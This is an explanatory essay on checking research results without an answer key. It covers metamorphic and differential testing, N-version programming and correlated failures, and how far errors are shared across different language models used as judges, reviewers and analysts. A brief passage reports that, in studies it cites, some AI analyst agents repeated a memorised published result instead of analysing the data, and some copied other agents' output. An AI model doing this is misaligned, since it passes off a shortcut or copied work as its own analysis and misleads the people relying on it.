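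The number of tests and the amount of code they ran don't explain the difference. In many cases, tests based on the description triggered the faulty behaviour less often, so their advantage probably came from more accurate expected outputs. The other tests were more likely to trigger the fault and still pass. The detection rates are low partly because the researchers deliberately chose faults that few existing tests caught. The tests used stated expected outputs, not metamorphic relations, and the models included small ones such as GPT-5-mini, so the exact figures may not carry over.

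*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that developers usually judge AI-written tests by whether they pass and cover the changed code. A test that expects a faulty program's wrong output meets both criteria, so developers may not notice the problem.

Li and Hai's experiment provides closer evidence, because it used metamorphic relations. In one version, the tester decided which tests applied by using a correct formulation of each planning problem, written by human annotators. In the other, the tester had to rely on the structure of the AI-written model under test. Detection fell from 44.5% to 29.2% across 6,947 models with planted errors.

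Detection fell most for models with a missing constraint. With the human formulation, the tests caught 42.9% of these, including every case where that formulation guaranteed that a test would apply. Without it, they caught none, because a constraint missing from the model was also missing from the tester's expectations. The tests still caught every model that maximised something it should have minimised, because the tester took the goal from the problem description, independently of the model.

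An AI system that takes expectations from a description sometimes misreads it. In a trial on 562 models with the right numerical answer, the tests flagged 155. About three-quarters of those flags arose because the AI system had misclassified a number or an item in the text, and so applied sound mathematics to the wrong thing.

Using a different AI system to write the relations may help, but *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) warns that Claude, GPT and DeepSeek may have similar blind spots because their training data overlap. The paper's test material came from all three, and people checked a fifth of it by hand.

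An author can write a relation that tests a premise without doubting the premise, which weakens the objection. A tester can write sin(x) = sin(π − x) without thinking about units, and it will still expose a unit error. Likewise, the AI author might suggest rewording the questions as a routine robustness check and discover B's fall by accident. Relations drawn from general knowledge of a subject can work this way, but relations derived from the study's own code or methods section are more likely to repeat its assumptions. It therefore makes sense to ask the model for relations in a fresh session that contains only the research question.

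Someone also has to interpret a violation. An author who is sure the questions were new could attribute B's fall to sensitivity to wording, mention this in the limitations, and leave the nine-point lead in the abstract.

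## Differential testing: comparing versions made separately

A reviewer who doesn't want to rely on the author's interpretation can have someone else redo the work without seeing the first attempt, then compare the two results.

In differential testing, software testers give the same inputs to two or more versions of a program and investigate every disagreement. Each version serves as a pseudo-oracle for the others, as Davis and Weyuker proposed. The comparison needs no answer key, so a computer can repeat it millions of times.

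### How testers find bugs in compilers

McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, described how a group at the computer maker Digital used the method on compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. The procedure went roughly like this:

1. Collect several compilers for the same language, in this case C.
2. Generate a random C program.
3. Compile it with each compiler, run the results and compare the outputs.
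4. Discard the test if all the outputs match.
5. If they differ, shorten the program step by step for as long as the difference remains.
6. Have a person work out which compiler is wrong.

Most of the effort goes into the second step. Random characters are easy to produce, but a compiler rejects them at once, so they test only the code that reads the input. McKeeman's group worked up through seven levels of quality, from random characters to programs that compile, run and resemble real ones. Shortening the programs matters too, because it is tedious to search 600 random lines for the one that caused the problem. The group's software tried 23 kinds of simplification, often compiling 10,000 or more times for one test, and typically reduced the program to a few lines.

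The method exposed new bugs every day that Digital used it. One compiler rejected the valid expression 1 == 1 == 1, and another crashed on a number that was too large. Most of the bugs were in the other companies' compilers, but a significant number were in Digital's own. Digital's developers did not welcome these reports, and "Nobody would do that" was a typical response to a random test.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, took the idea much further with a program generator called Csmith. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, both very widely used compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the 79 the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. For example, a version of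 GCC that shipped with Ubuntu Linux translated one short function so that it treated 1 as greater than 255.

Csmith found errors even in CompCert, a compiler whose central parts have a machine-checked proof of correctness. Some were in parts that the proof did not cover. Another arose because the formal description of the target machine left out a limit on the size of a number. It took an outside comparison to reveal these gaps in the proof. But after about six years of processor time, Csmith had found no wrong translations in the newest development version, so the proof had evidently removed a kind of bug that all the other compilers had.

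### What a disagreement proves

If the specification allows only one correct result and two versions give different results, at least one version is wrong. The tester can know this without knowing the correct result. The larger error must be at least half the gap between the results, so if one version gives 10 and another gives 14, at least one of them is off by 2 or more.

The specification often allows more than one result. The C standard leaves 191 kinds of operation undefined and lets the compiler choose in 52 others, so Yang and colleagues put much of their work into generating programs whose output doesn't depend on any of these.

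Research questions are seldom that tightly specified. *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (Wilson, 2021) describes a project in which independent analysts tested two hypotheses about gender, status and how much people talk in meetings. They all had the same data but could choose how to measure status, for example by job title or by citations. The 29 analyses that met the project's standards gave widely different results, including significant effects in opposite directions. These differences show that the answer depended on a choice the question had left open, which a reader of any single analysis would not have known. They don't show that any of the analysts made a mistake.

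With three or more versions, a majority vote will mark a correct version as faulty if the others share an error. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, compares experiments that handled disagreements differently. In one, programmers examined all three versions after any discrepancy and found 31 of 33 known faults. In two others, a fault counted as found only if the faulty program was outvoted, and the totals were 18 of 27 and 123 of 270. The experiments also used different programs, so the procedure may explain only part of the gap.

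Agreement between versions proves much less than disagreement. Two versions may agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake, and comparing them can't show which. Yang and colleagues call this an inherent limitation of the method when there is no oracle. How strongly agreement suggests that the versions are correct therefore depends on how often separately written versions fail together, which researchers have measured.

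### Nine seismic packages

Oil companies look for oil and gas by sending sound into the ground and recording the echoes. Software turns the recordings, which are often at least half noise, into a picture of the rock. The companies that write this software keep their code secret because they are rivals, and by 1990 they had separately written several packages that implemented the same published mathematics.

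Les Hatton and Andy Roberts gave nine of these packages the same data (Hatton 1997, *The T-Experiments*). A 46-page document fixed the order of the processing steps and the value of every setting. All nine packages were written in Fortran and had around 750,000 lines each, of which the experiment used perhaps 150,000.

After the packages had read the data from tape, they agreed to within 0.001%, apart from subtle errors in two of them. A few steps later, they differed by about 8%, and a difference of 5% was visible to the eye. The differences jumped to between 30% and 100% during the heaviest calculations and were around 100% by the time a geologist would start to interpret the picture.

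Hatton compared this with other sources of disagreement:

| What differs | Significant figures that agree |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the rounding in the computer's arithmetic | 6 |
| The machine and compiler, with the same package | 4 |
| The release, as developers keep changing one package | 1–2 |
| The package | 1 |

Geologists needed two or three significant figures for some of their conclusions. Experienced geologists who looked at the nine pictures confirmed that the differences could change their view of where the gas was, and Hatton estimated that a well drilled in the wrong place cost $20 million.

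The cause was faulty software. Some results were shifted by one or two time steps, a typical sign that a programmer had counted from 0 in one place and from 1 in another. Several times, Hatton and Roberts reported a discrepancy to a package's developers. Each time, the developers found a fault, and fixing it removed the discrepancy. These faults had survived for years in companies with written testing policies.

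In the abstract of their 1994 paper, which Wilson reproduces, they report that disagreement grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code and call the disagreement "nonrandom". Wilson takes this to mean that programmers working on different packages made similar mistakes. Hatton's fuller account doesn't quite establish that. He reports that the differences followed features of the data, that the results clustered into groups, and that no single package was always the outlier. Shared mistakes would produce clusters, but he doesn't trace any cluster to a shared mistake.

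Each correction brought the packages closer together. Hatton later pointed out in *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method* that nobody could say what they were converging to, because the rock is out of reach and drilling disturbs it. The 46-page document also limited what the experiment could reveal. It specified the algorithms, which ensured that the differences came from the software, but if one of those algorithms rested on a false assumption about rock, all nine packages would have shared that assumption.

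### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known measurement of shared mistakes comes from safety engineering. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system acts on the majority output. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the method's leading advocate, hoped that separate teams would rarely make the same errors. Some engineers went further and calculated reliability as if the versions failed independently.

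John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1985; journal version 1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program read radar data and decided whether to launch a missile at an incoming object. After the students had tested their own work, each version had to pass 200 trial inputs. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million inputs chosen to resemble real use.

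Six of the versions never failed, the average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the worst failed on 0.9%. But two or more versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a statistical test rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

In averages they published later, a single version failed on 0.07% of inputs, or 700 in a million, and at least two versions in a set of three failed together on 40 in a million. If the versions had failed independently, the rate for sets of three would have been about 3 × 0.0007², or 1.5 in a million. The measured rate was more than 20 times as high. Voting among three versions still cut failures by a factor of about 18, but it would have cut them by a factor of nearly 500 if the failures had been independent.

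In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined the programs to find out why different versions failed on the same inputs. Sometimes programmers at both universities had made equivalent logical errors, apparently because some parts of the problem were harder than others. Other errors looked unrelated, and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs, yet they also caused failures on the same inputs. This happened because certain special cases were difficult in several ways, and different programmers made mistakes on different aspects of them.

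### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quote their objections and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

**Students wrote the programs as coursework.** The critics' own experiments also used students, though at least one paid them. Knight and Leveson suspected that professionals might make even less varied mistakes. One of their participants had more than ten years of professional experience, yet this person's faults coincided with those of a student at the other university who had no such experience.

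The critics also thought 200 trial inputs were far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that these inputs only screened programs the students had already tested. Their versions failed less often than those in any of the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. Knight and Leveson also cited a study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. Testers can overlook the same special cases as programmers.

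Another complaint was that a six-page specification for a program of a few hundred lines left little room for variety. One UCLA experiment had used a 64-page specification. According to Knight and Leveson, it was longer because it prescribed the algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less room.

The critics relied mainly on this UCLA experiment, which used six versions in six languages and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that a vote fails when versions go wrong on the same input, whether or not the faults are identical, and that the UCLA papers did not report how often this happened. A NASA-led group that included Kelly later ran the same kind of test on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

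The reply is convincing on most points, and the NASA result makes it hard to blame the outcome on one group's methods. But the effect may be smaller in other programs. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for their program, and Bishop suggests that this program may have been close to a worst case because it contained so many either-or conditions.

Suppose a program should order a launch if any of several conditions is true. A mistake in one condition can change the output only when all the others are false. If that happens on 1 input in 20, mistakes in two versions stay hidden on the same 19 out of 20 inputs. Even if the mistakes are independent, the visible failures will coincide 20 times as often as independent failures would. Bishop calls this effect error masking and estimates that it could raise joint failures in the missile program by a factor of 10 to 100. The measured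 excess falls within that range, so masking may account for much of it, alongside the equivalent errors that Brilliant and colleagues found. Masking is a good reason to compare the versions' intermediate results as well as their final ones.

### Why separate authors fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically that separately written versions were unlikely to fail independently. Their model starts from all the programs that programmers might write for a given specification. For each input *x*, θ(*x*) is the share of those programs that fail on *x*, so it is small for easy inputs and large for hard ones.

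Pick two programs at random, without letting the choice of one affect the other. On a given input, each fails with probability θ(*x*), so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is E[θ²]. Since the variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])², this gives

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here (E[θ])² is the joint failure rate that independence would predict, and Var(θ) is the excess. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if θ is the same for every input that can occur. So even if the programmers have no contact, their programs will fail together more often than independence would predict, unless all those inputs are equally hard.

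Suppose θ is 0.5 on 2% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Each version then fails on 1% of inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.01% of inputs (0.01 × 0.01), but they fail together on 0.5% (0.02 × 0.5²), 50 times as often. When one version fails, the other has a 50% chance of failing on the same input.

In each row of the next table, a single version fails on 1% of inputs. Only the concentration of the failures changes.

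| Where versions fail | Both of two fail | At least two of three fail | Share of one version's failures that a second avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.01 on every input | 0.01% | 0.03% | 99% |
| θ = 0.1 on 10% of inputs | 0.1% | 0.28% | 90% |
| θ = 0.5 on 2% of inputs | 0.5% | 1% | 50% |
| θ = 1 on 1% of inputs | 1% | 1% | 0% |

With θ at 0.5 on the hard inputs, a vote among three versions, or even 101, fails as often as a single version. Comparing the versions and investigating every difference works much better. Ten versions would all fail on a given hard input only about one time in a thousand, so nearly every hard input would produce a disagreement.

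The bottom row describes a shared-premise error. Versions written from the same false premise all fail on the inputs it affects, so they never disagree on those inputs, no matter how many versions there are.

Variety in how people work can improve on independence. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, describe an extension by Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller for versions made by two different methods, such as different languages or development tools. The chance that both fail becomes

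E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the failure probabilities under each method. The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other. If each method fails half the time on 2% of inputs, but on a *different* 2%, the two versions never fail together. Bishop reports a real case of negative correlation from an experiment on reactor safety software. When one version's fault showed, the output was always a wrong 1, and when the other's did, it was always a wrong 0, so one of the two was always right.

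Popov and Littlewood regard the original model as essentially conceptual, because nobody can easily measure how θ varies. The model gives an average over all possible pairs and can't predict how a particular pair will behave. They also warn that testing versions against each other may make them more reliable but less diverse. Programmers who correct every disagreement remove the errors that differ between versions but leave the shared ones, so agreement after this process is weaker evidence of correctness than agreement before it.

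### Why the compilers did better

Yang and colleagues knew of Knight and Leveson's result and looked for the same pattern in compilers, but in three years of testing they never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a Csmith program. Because they checked by hand which side was right, they would have noticed if a wrong majority had outvoted a correct compiler, but not if every compiler had been wrong in the same way.

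Their explanation is that most compiler bugs arise where the compiler rearranges its internal version of the program to make it run faster. GCC and LLVM represent programs quite differently at that stage, so what is hard for one may not be hard for the other. In terms of the model, the covariance was close to zero or negative.

Csmith also concentrates on these internal stages and, as its makers acknowledge, is poor at finding places where a compiler departs from the C standard. If compiler writers have misread the same obscure passage of the standard, Csmith would probably not reveal it. The compiler study and the missile study are therefore compatible. Versions tend to make different errors where their internal methods differ, but they may still misinterpret a difficult requirement in the same way.

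### Errors in the specification

Bishop reviewed nine multi-version experiments and found that faults common to several versions came mainly from the specification. In one experiment, on reactor protection software, 12 of the 104 faults found came from the specification. Acceptance testing left 18 faults, 10 of them from the specification. Ordinary testing had removed the coding mistakes first, so a larger proportion of the remaining faults were the kind that several versions have in common. Similarly, when AI models answered the same question repeatedly, errors that varied from one answer to the next became rarer in larger models, but errors that stayed the same did not.

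Comparing separate versions can reveal a *vague* specification, because people fill the gaps differently. Teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote another reactor protection program, and comparing their versions revealed seven faults, all due to omissions or ambiguities in the requirements. Five of the faults appeared in only one version, and the other teams had guessed differently.

A clear specification that asks for the wrong thing is more dangerous, because all the teams will follow it and their programs will agree. Bishop calls this "high conformity to the wrong specification". Something close to this happened with the three teams' corrected programs. The researchers regarded them as perfect until a comparison with a later set of versions exposed a shared fault, caused by an incorrect acceptance test.

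### A second version of the leaked-test study

A reviewer who wants a second version of the leaked-test study has several options, which differ in what they take from the original.

| Second version | What it takes from the original | B's expected score | Exposes the leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new scoring script | The questions and B's answers | 71% | No |
| A new run by another team | The questions and both finished methods | 71% | No |
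| B rebuilt from its description, with newly collected training text | The questions | 62% if the new text contains none of them | Only in that case |
| A new exam written by another team | Both finished methods | 62% | Yes |

The new scoring script is a good differential test of the scoring, because the two totals would probably differ if the original script had marked some answers wrongly. But both scripts use the same questions, so their agreement is equally likely whether or not the questions were new (a likelihood ratio of 1).

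The team that writes its own exam gets 62% for both methods, so B's nine-point lead disappears. This result is convincing only if the exam is long enough. With 1,000 new questions, the difference between a nine-point lead and no lead is about three standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. With 200 questions, it is only about 1.7 standard errors, and the original author could reasonably attribute the second team's result to chance.

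Even the clear result shows only that the two studies can't both be right about how B performs on new questions of the same kind. The new exam might cover subjects where B is weak. A's steady 62% suggests that the exam is no harder overall, but the teams would still have to compare the subjects and B's answers to find the cause.

Two teams can also share a premise without sharing any files. Suppose both follow a standard procedure that requires taking questions from a public archive of past exams. The second team picks 1,000 different questions, but B's training text includes much of the archive, so B wins again. The procedure serves as the specification in this example, and the second team followed it correctly.

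The second version needs to get the premise in doubt from a different source. New code helps if the doubt is about the code, new data if it is about the data, and a newly written specification if it is about what the study set out to measure.

The reviewer doesn't have to know in advance which premise is false. This is an advantage over metamorphic relations, which require somebody to think of a revealing change. A second team might write its own exam just because that was easier than getting permission to use the old one, and the new exam would expose the leak even though the team hadn't suspected it. When nobody knows where the error might be, it makes sense to let the second team choose as much as possible for itself. This used to require paying for the whole study twice. An AI system can now produce a second version for much less, but it may make the same choices as the AI system that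 wrote the first.

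## Whether different AI models count as separate versions

A second version from another company's model may still contain the same false premise. The two models have different weights and were trained by different people, but their training data probably overlap. How much the second model helps depends on how often both are wrong on the same input, as it did for the missile programs that Knight and Leveson tested.

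### When both models are wrong

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake, using two public leaderboards that record many models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. For the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two wrong answers were the same. Counting all agreements would have revealed little, because good models agree whenever both are right.

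| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer (average pair) | If models picked wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Nearly every pair of models gave the same wrong answer more often than random chance would predict. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. Using one to check the other may be almost the same as asking one model twice.

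More accurate models agreed more in their errors. On Helm, the researchers' regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average. A shared company adds only about two points. On HuggingFace, accuracy matters less, adding about five points for such a pair, while a shared company adds nearly seven and a shared architecture nearly eight.

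Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of the accuracy effect. If a key is wrong, the leaderboard counts the right answer as an error, and every model that gives it appears to make the same error. Accurate models make few real errors, so these scoring mistakes would be a larger share of their recorded errors.

Shared errors also distort the results when one model marks another's work. Kim, Garg and colleagues used the answers of the best model from each company as the answer key for the other models. These judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts any wrong answer it would also have given.

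Random choice is a low bar, since some wrong options tempt almost everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, set a higher one. They put the questions from ten benchmarks to 38 models, five times each, and paired every answer from one model with every answer from another. Their measure, correlated wrong-answer agreement, is

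CWA = (pairings where both are wrong with the same answer) / (pairings where at least one is wrong)

For two models that err independently, the expected value is

E = h × p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and h is the chance that two wrong answers from the *other* models match. The final score is κ = (CWA − E) / (1 − E), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for the most agreement possible.

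Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of questions and at least one on 36%. If other models' wrong answers match 60% of the time, E is 0.6 × 4/36, or about 0.07. Suppose both models are actually wrong on 12% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 9%. At least one is then wrong on 28%, so CWA is 9/28, or 0.32, and κ is about 0.27.

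Tieman and Markou then asked which differences between models go with a low κ. They used file compression, which shortens two texts more when they share patterns, to compare how the models put text together. Average κ fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. This relationship is modest, and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers to open-ended questions didn't go with a lower κ, which averaged about 0.14 both for the pairs closest in meaning and for those furthest apart.

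### What extra votes are worth

Statisticians can convert correlated voters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied the formula to models that judged which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one set of comparisons, but their errors correlated at 0.56. Three such judges provide as much evidence as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent ones. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 1.8, because n_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ.

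The formula describes how precise an average is, not how often a majority vote is right. Still, the same problem appears with other models and tasks. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 30 rough numerical estimates from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. A majority vote of the models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. On questions that several models missed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

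Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's poor result to these shared errors, which is only partly fair. The vote gave two models that scored below 60% the same weight as the best one, and it did beat the average model, which scored about 75%. But if 15 models of that accuracy had made independent errors, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time, so shared errors lowered the vote's accuracy considerably.

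At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. With four options per question, 15 models that guessed at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time, so the figure is weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the models collectively know the answers.

Models from different companies can also make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average.

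An error in this study is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so the correlation includes shared surprise as well as shared mistakes. If two forecasters rightly give an event a 10% chance and it happens, both have an error of −0.9. But human forecasters share surprises too, and Spiro cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for them. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The models are old, so the exact correlation may not hold for their successors.

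### One approach, 150 analysts

Different models have much more room to disagree in a whole analysis than on a multiple-choice question, which has only a few wrong answers. In an analysis, the analyst decides which data to drop, what to adjust for and how to measure the outcome.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had four models carry out about 5,000 complete analyses of three datasets. The researchers fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and an AI auditor rejected a third of the runs as unsound. The remaining analyses still disagreed about whether the hypothesis held, and on one dataset even about the direction of the effect. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis also differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most sceptical and the most confirmation-seeking instructions.

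Bertran and colleagues warn that their AI analysts may share blind spots from their training data. In early trials, some agents didn't analyse the data and instead repeated a published result learned in training. Two agents that did this would agree, but both would be relying on the same paper.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) found a clearer example of a choice that every analyst shared. They ran 150 agents, all Claude models, on ten years of trading data for a large US stock-market fund. Each agent estimated the yearly change in six features of the market. The researchers kept the agents apart because in trial runs some had found and copied other agents' output. The results varied widely. For trading volume, agents that measured it in dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%.

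Yet all 150 agents used the same basic approach of fitting a straight-line trend to the data. In an earlier study of similar questions, 58% of the 164 teams of human researchers worked with relative changes from one period to the next, but none of the agents did.

The choice can affect the result. If a measure goes from 100 to 50 and back to 100, its trend is zero, but its relative changes are −50% and +100%, which average to a rise of 25%. Nobody has shown that the trend was the wrong choice for the stock-market data. But a reader can't tell from the 150 results alone what the other approach would have given, and might not realise that there was one.

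Gao and Xiao point out that their instructions asked for an average change per year, which may have steered the agents toward a trend. If so, the shared choice came from the prompt, and another company's model might have made the same choice when given that prompt.

It may seem odd that analysts can disagree so much and still share a premise. But each analyst's result can be split into parts:

result = truth + shared error + individual error

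A shared error moves all the results together, so it doesn't affect the spread between them. Suppose 150 agents reanalyse the files of the leaked-test study. Some drop a subject, some mark more strictly, and some give harder questions more weight. Their estimates of B's lead might range from 5 to 13 points. This range would seem to reflect the uncertainty, but it excludes the true lead, which is zero.

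Mapping the analysts' choices has a similar limit. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that extracts choices from AI analysts' code, including those their write-ups never mention, and groups them into forks where the analyses branch. If every analyst makes the same choice, the tool has no fork to show, and someone has to bring in the alternative from outside.

Letting the agents review one another didn't settle their disagreements either. After written AI reviews, 42% of Gao and Xiao's agents changed how they measured something, but the spread of results stayed almost the same. When the agents then saw the five top-rated reports, many of the differences disappeared, mostly because the agents imitated those reports. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement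 that analysts reach after seeing each other's work is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

### Reviewers that overlap and still add something

Different models don't always make the same mistakes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, the best system caught 71 of 100 planted errors, and all the systems together caught 93. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and a pool of more efficient models used the same reviewing software. All three flagged only 32% of the paragraphs that at least one of them flagged. Tan and colleagues found a pair of models in which one shared only 9.6% of the other's consistent errors.

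*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors, while the errors of eight other models correlated with one another at about 0.90. Because the study used only 62 tasks, the true correlation between Claude and Gemini could be as high as 0.36. That would still be far below the 0.74 that Spiro measured between an earlier Claude and an earlier Gemini on forecasts. The similarity between two models seems to depend heavily on the task, so a low correlation on one kind of work doesn't guarantee a low correlation on another.

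Evidence from reviews of real papers is mixed. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals with reviews by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The researchers split each review into separate criticisms and paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another. A pair overlapped if both criticisms made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. Two AI reviews overlapped in 21% of pairs, two human reviews in 3%, and an AI and a human review in 5%.

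These percentages exaggerate the difference, because the AI reviews were shorter. The researchers limited each AI review to five criticisms, and the AI reviews averaged 4.2, compared with 8.8 for the human reviews. If two reviews of four criticisms each have three in common, 3 of the 16 pairs match, or 19%. If two reviews of nine criticisms each have three in common, only 3 of the 81 pairs match, or 4%.

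A fairer measure is the share of one reviewer's criticisms that another reviewer also made. For two human reviewers, this was 26%. For two AI reviewers, the average lengths suggest about 90%, if each criticism matched at most one other. By this measure, the gap is between three and four to one, rather than seven to one. The study's design may account for some of this still large gap, because the AI reviewers all worked from the same prompt and the limit of five criticisms probably pushed them toward the most prominent faults.

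About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms did not appear in any human review, and experts judged 82% of these correct. An AI reviewer may therefore add more to a panel of humans than to a panel of other AI reviewers.

Conference reviews are also becoming more alike as reviewers use AI. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) measured overlap between reviews at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, by dividing the number of problems two reviews shared by the number in the review that listed fewer. Average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs on the same papers. Unflagged reviews became more alike too, perhaps because the detector misses some uses of AI. A third review still added an average of 5.5 new problems, down from 6.1 the year before.

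Different models can find many of the same errors, each catch some that the others miss, and still all miss the same ones. Suppose a batch of papers contains 100 errors. Thirty depend on premises that every model shares, so no model finds them. Each model has a 70% chance of finding each of the other 70, independently of the other models. On average, one model finds 49 errors and three together find about 68, so pooling helps a lot. But any two models find about 34 of the same errors, so their reviews look repetitive. A second model misses about 36 of the 51 errors that the first misses, and 30 of those stay hidden however many models the editor adds.

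Pooling works better than voting here because it keeps errors that only one model reported. If the editor kept only the errors that at least two of the three models reported, the total would drop from 68 to 55. However, pooling requires somebody to deal with every model's false alarms.

### Which differences help

Whether two models come from different companies is a poor guide to whether they count as separate versions. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors correlated at 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Models from the same company can also choose different methods. Of Gao and Xiao's agents, 87% of those running Claude Sonnet measured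 market efficiency by autocorrelation, while all of those running Claude Opus used variance ratios. Yet when Gao and Xiao repeated the study with OpenAI's models, the typical estimate for one measure of trading costs was a fall of 6.2% a year, the same as with Claude.

Measuring how differently two models err is more reliable. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing both models on a small set of examples with trusted answers and looking for shared mistakes. This test can't reveal a mistake that the trusted answers also contain, and the examples have to resemble the real work.

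Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent, but it may not make their majority vote more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six leading ones, the equivalent number of independent judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second, harder set of comparisons, the mixed panel did better, scoring 71.3% to 68.0%. Weaker models may be more useful for raising objections than for voting.

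There is less direct evidence about training data. Spiro suggests that models err alike because they learn from overlapping text and go through similar later training, but did not test either explanation. Hossain and colleagues tested one kind of later training, which teaches a model to prefer better responses. It slightly reduced the correlation between three small models, so it probably isn't what makes the leading models so similar.

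Tools and information can matter more than the choice of model. Some of the hardest questions about Colombian law concerned a document missing from the prompt or a court ruling too recent to be in the models' training data. Using fifteen models instead of one didn't make up for the missing document, though any of them might have answered correctly with it. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, the AI reviewers could open the authors' code, and several experts praised them for finding problems there. One expert said they don't regularly read code because it takes too long.

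A reviewer can also impose a different method. Gao and Xiao's agents would presumably have worked with relative changes if someone had told them to. It is hard to know which alternatives to ask for, but models can help with that too. Later in the study, Gao and Xiao had one agent list the possible choices in a published analysis, a second reject the unsound ones, and a third run the rest. They repeated this on ten papers with another company's models, which reached the same overall conclusion on six. When one list lacked a decisive choice, the paper usually looked more robust than it did with the other list, so it makes sense to combine lists from several models and add any choices that human specialists suggest.

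In the leaked-test study, what the second model has to work with would probably matter more than who built it:

| What the second model has that the first lacked | What it could do |
|---|---|
| A different developer | Point out that nobody has searched B's training text, if it happens to think of that |
| Different training data | Recall that some of the questions come from old exams |
| A web search tool | Find those exams online and see when they appeared |
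| B's training text | Find the 300 questions with a simple search |
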